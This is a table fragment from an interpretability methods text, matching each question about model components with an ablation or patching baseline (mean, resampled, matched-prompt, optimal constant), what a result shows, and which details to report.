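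| Which parts determine the kind of answer as well as the answer? | Mean over general text | A faithful circuit: it works without task context from the rest of the model | Which text, and whether the average pools token positions |
| Given the kind of answer, which parts pick the right one? | Mean over neutral task prompts, such as ABC prompts | A faithful circuit: it picks the answer when the rest supplies the context | How the prompts differ from the task, and how many the average includes |
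| Is this component irrelevant to the behaviour? | Resampled activations | No damage: the behaviour doesn't depend on what this component encodes about the present prompt | The pool of prompts, the number of draws, whether components share a draw, and whether averaging comes before or after scoring |
| Where does the model carry one particular difference? | Activations from matched prompts | A changed answer: the component carries something that differs between the prompts | What the pairs vary and hold fixed, the direction of patching, and results for other kinds of pair |
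| How well could the model do without this component's information? | Optimal constant | A large gap: no constant does better on this task and loss, if training found the best one | Training data and length, results on separate prompts, and a comparison with random circuits |
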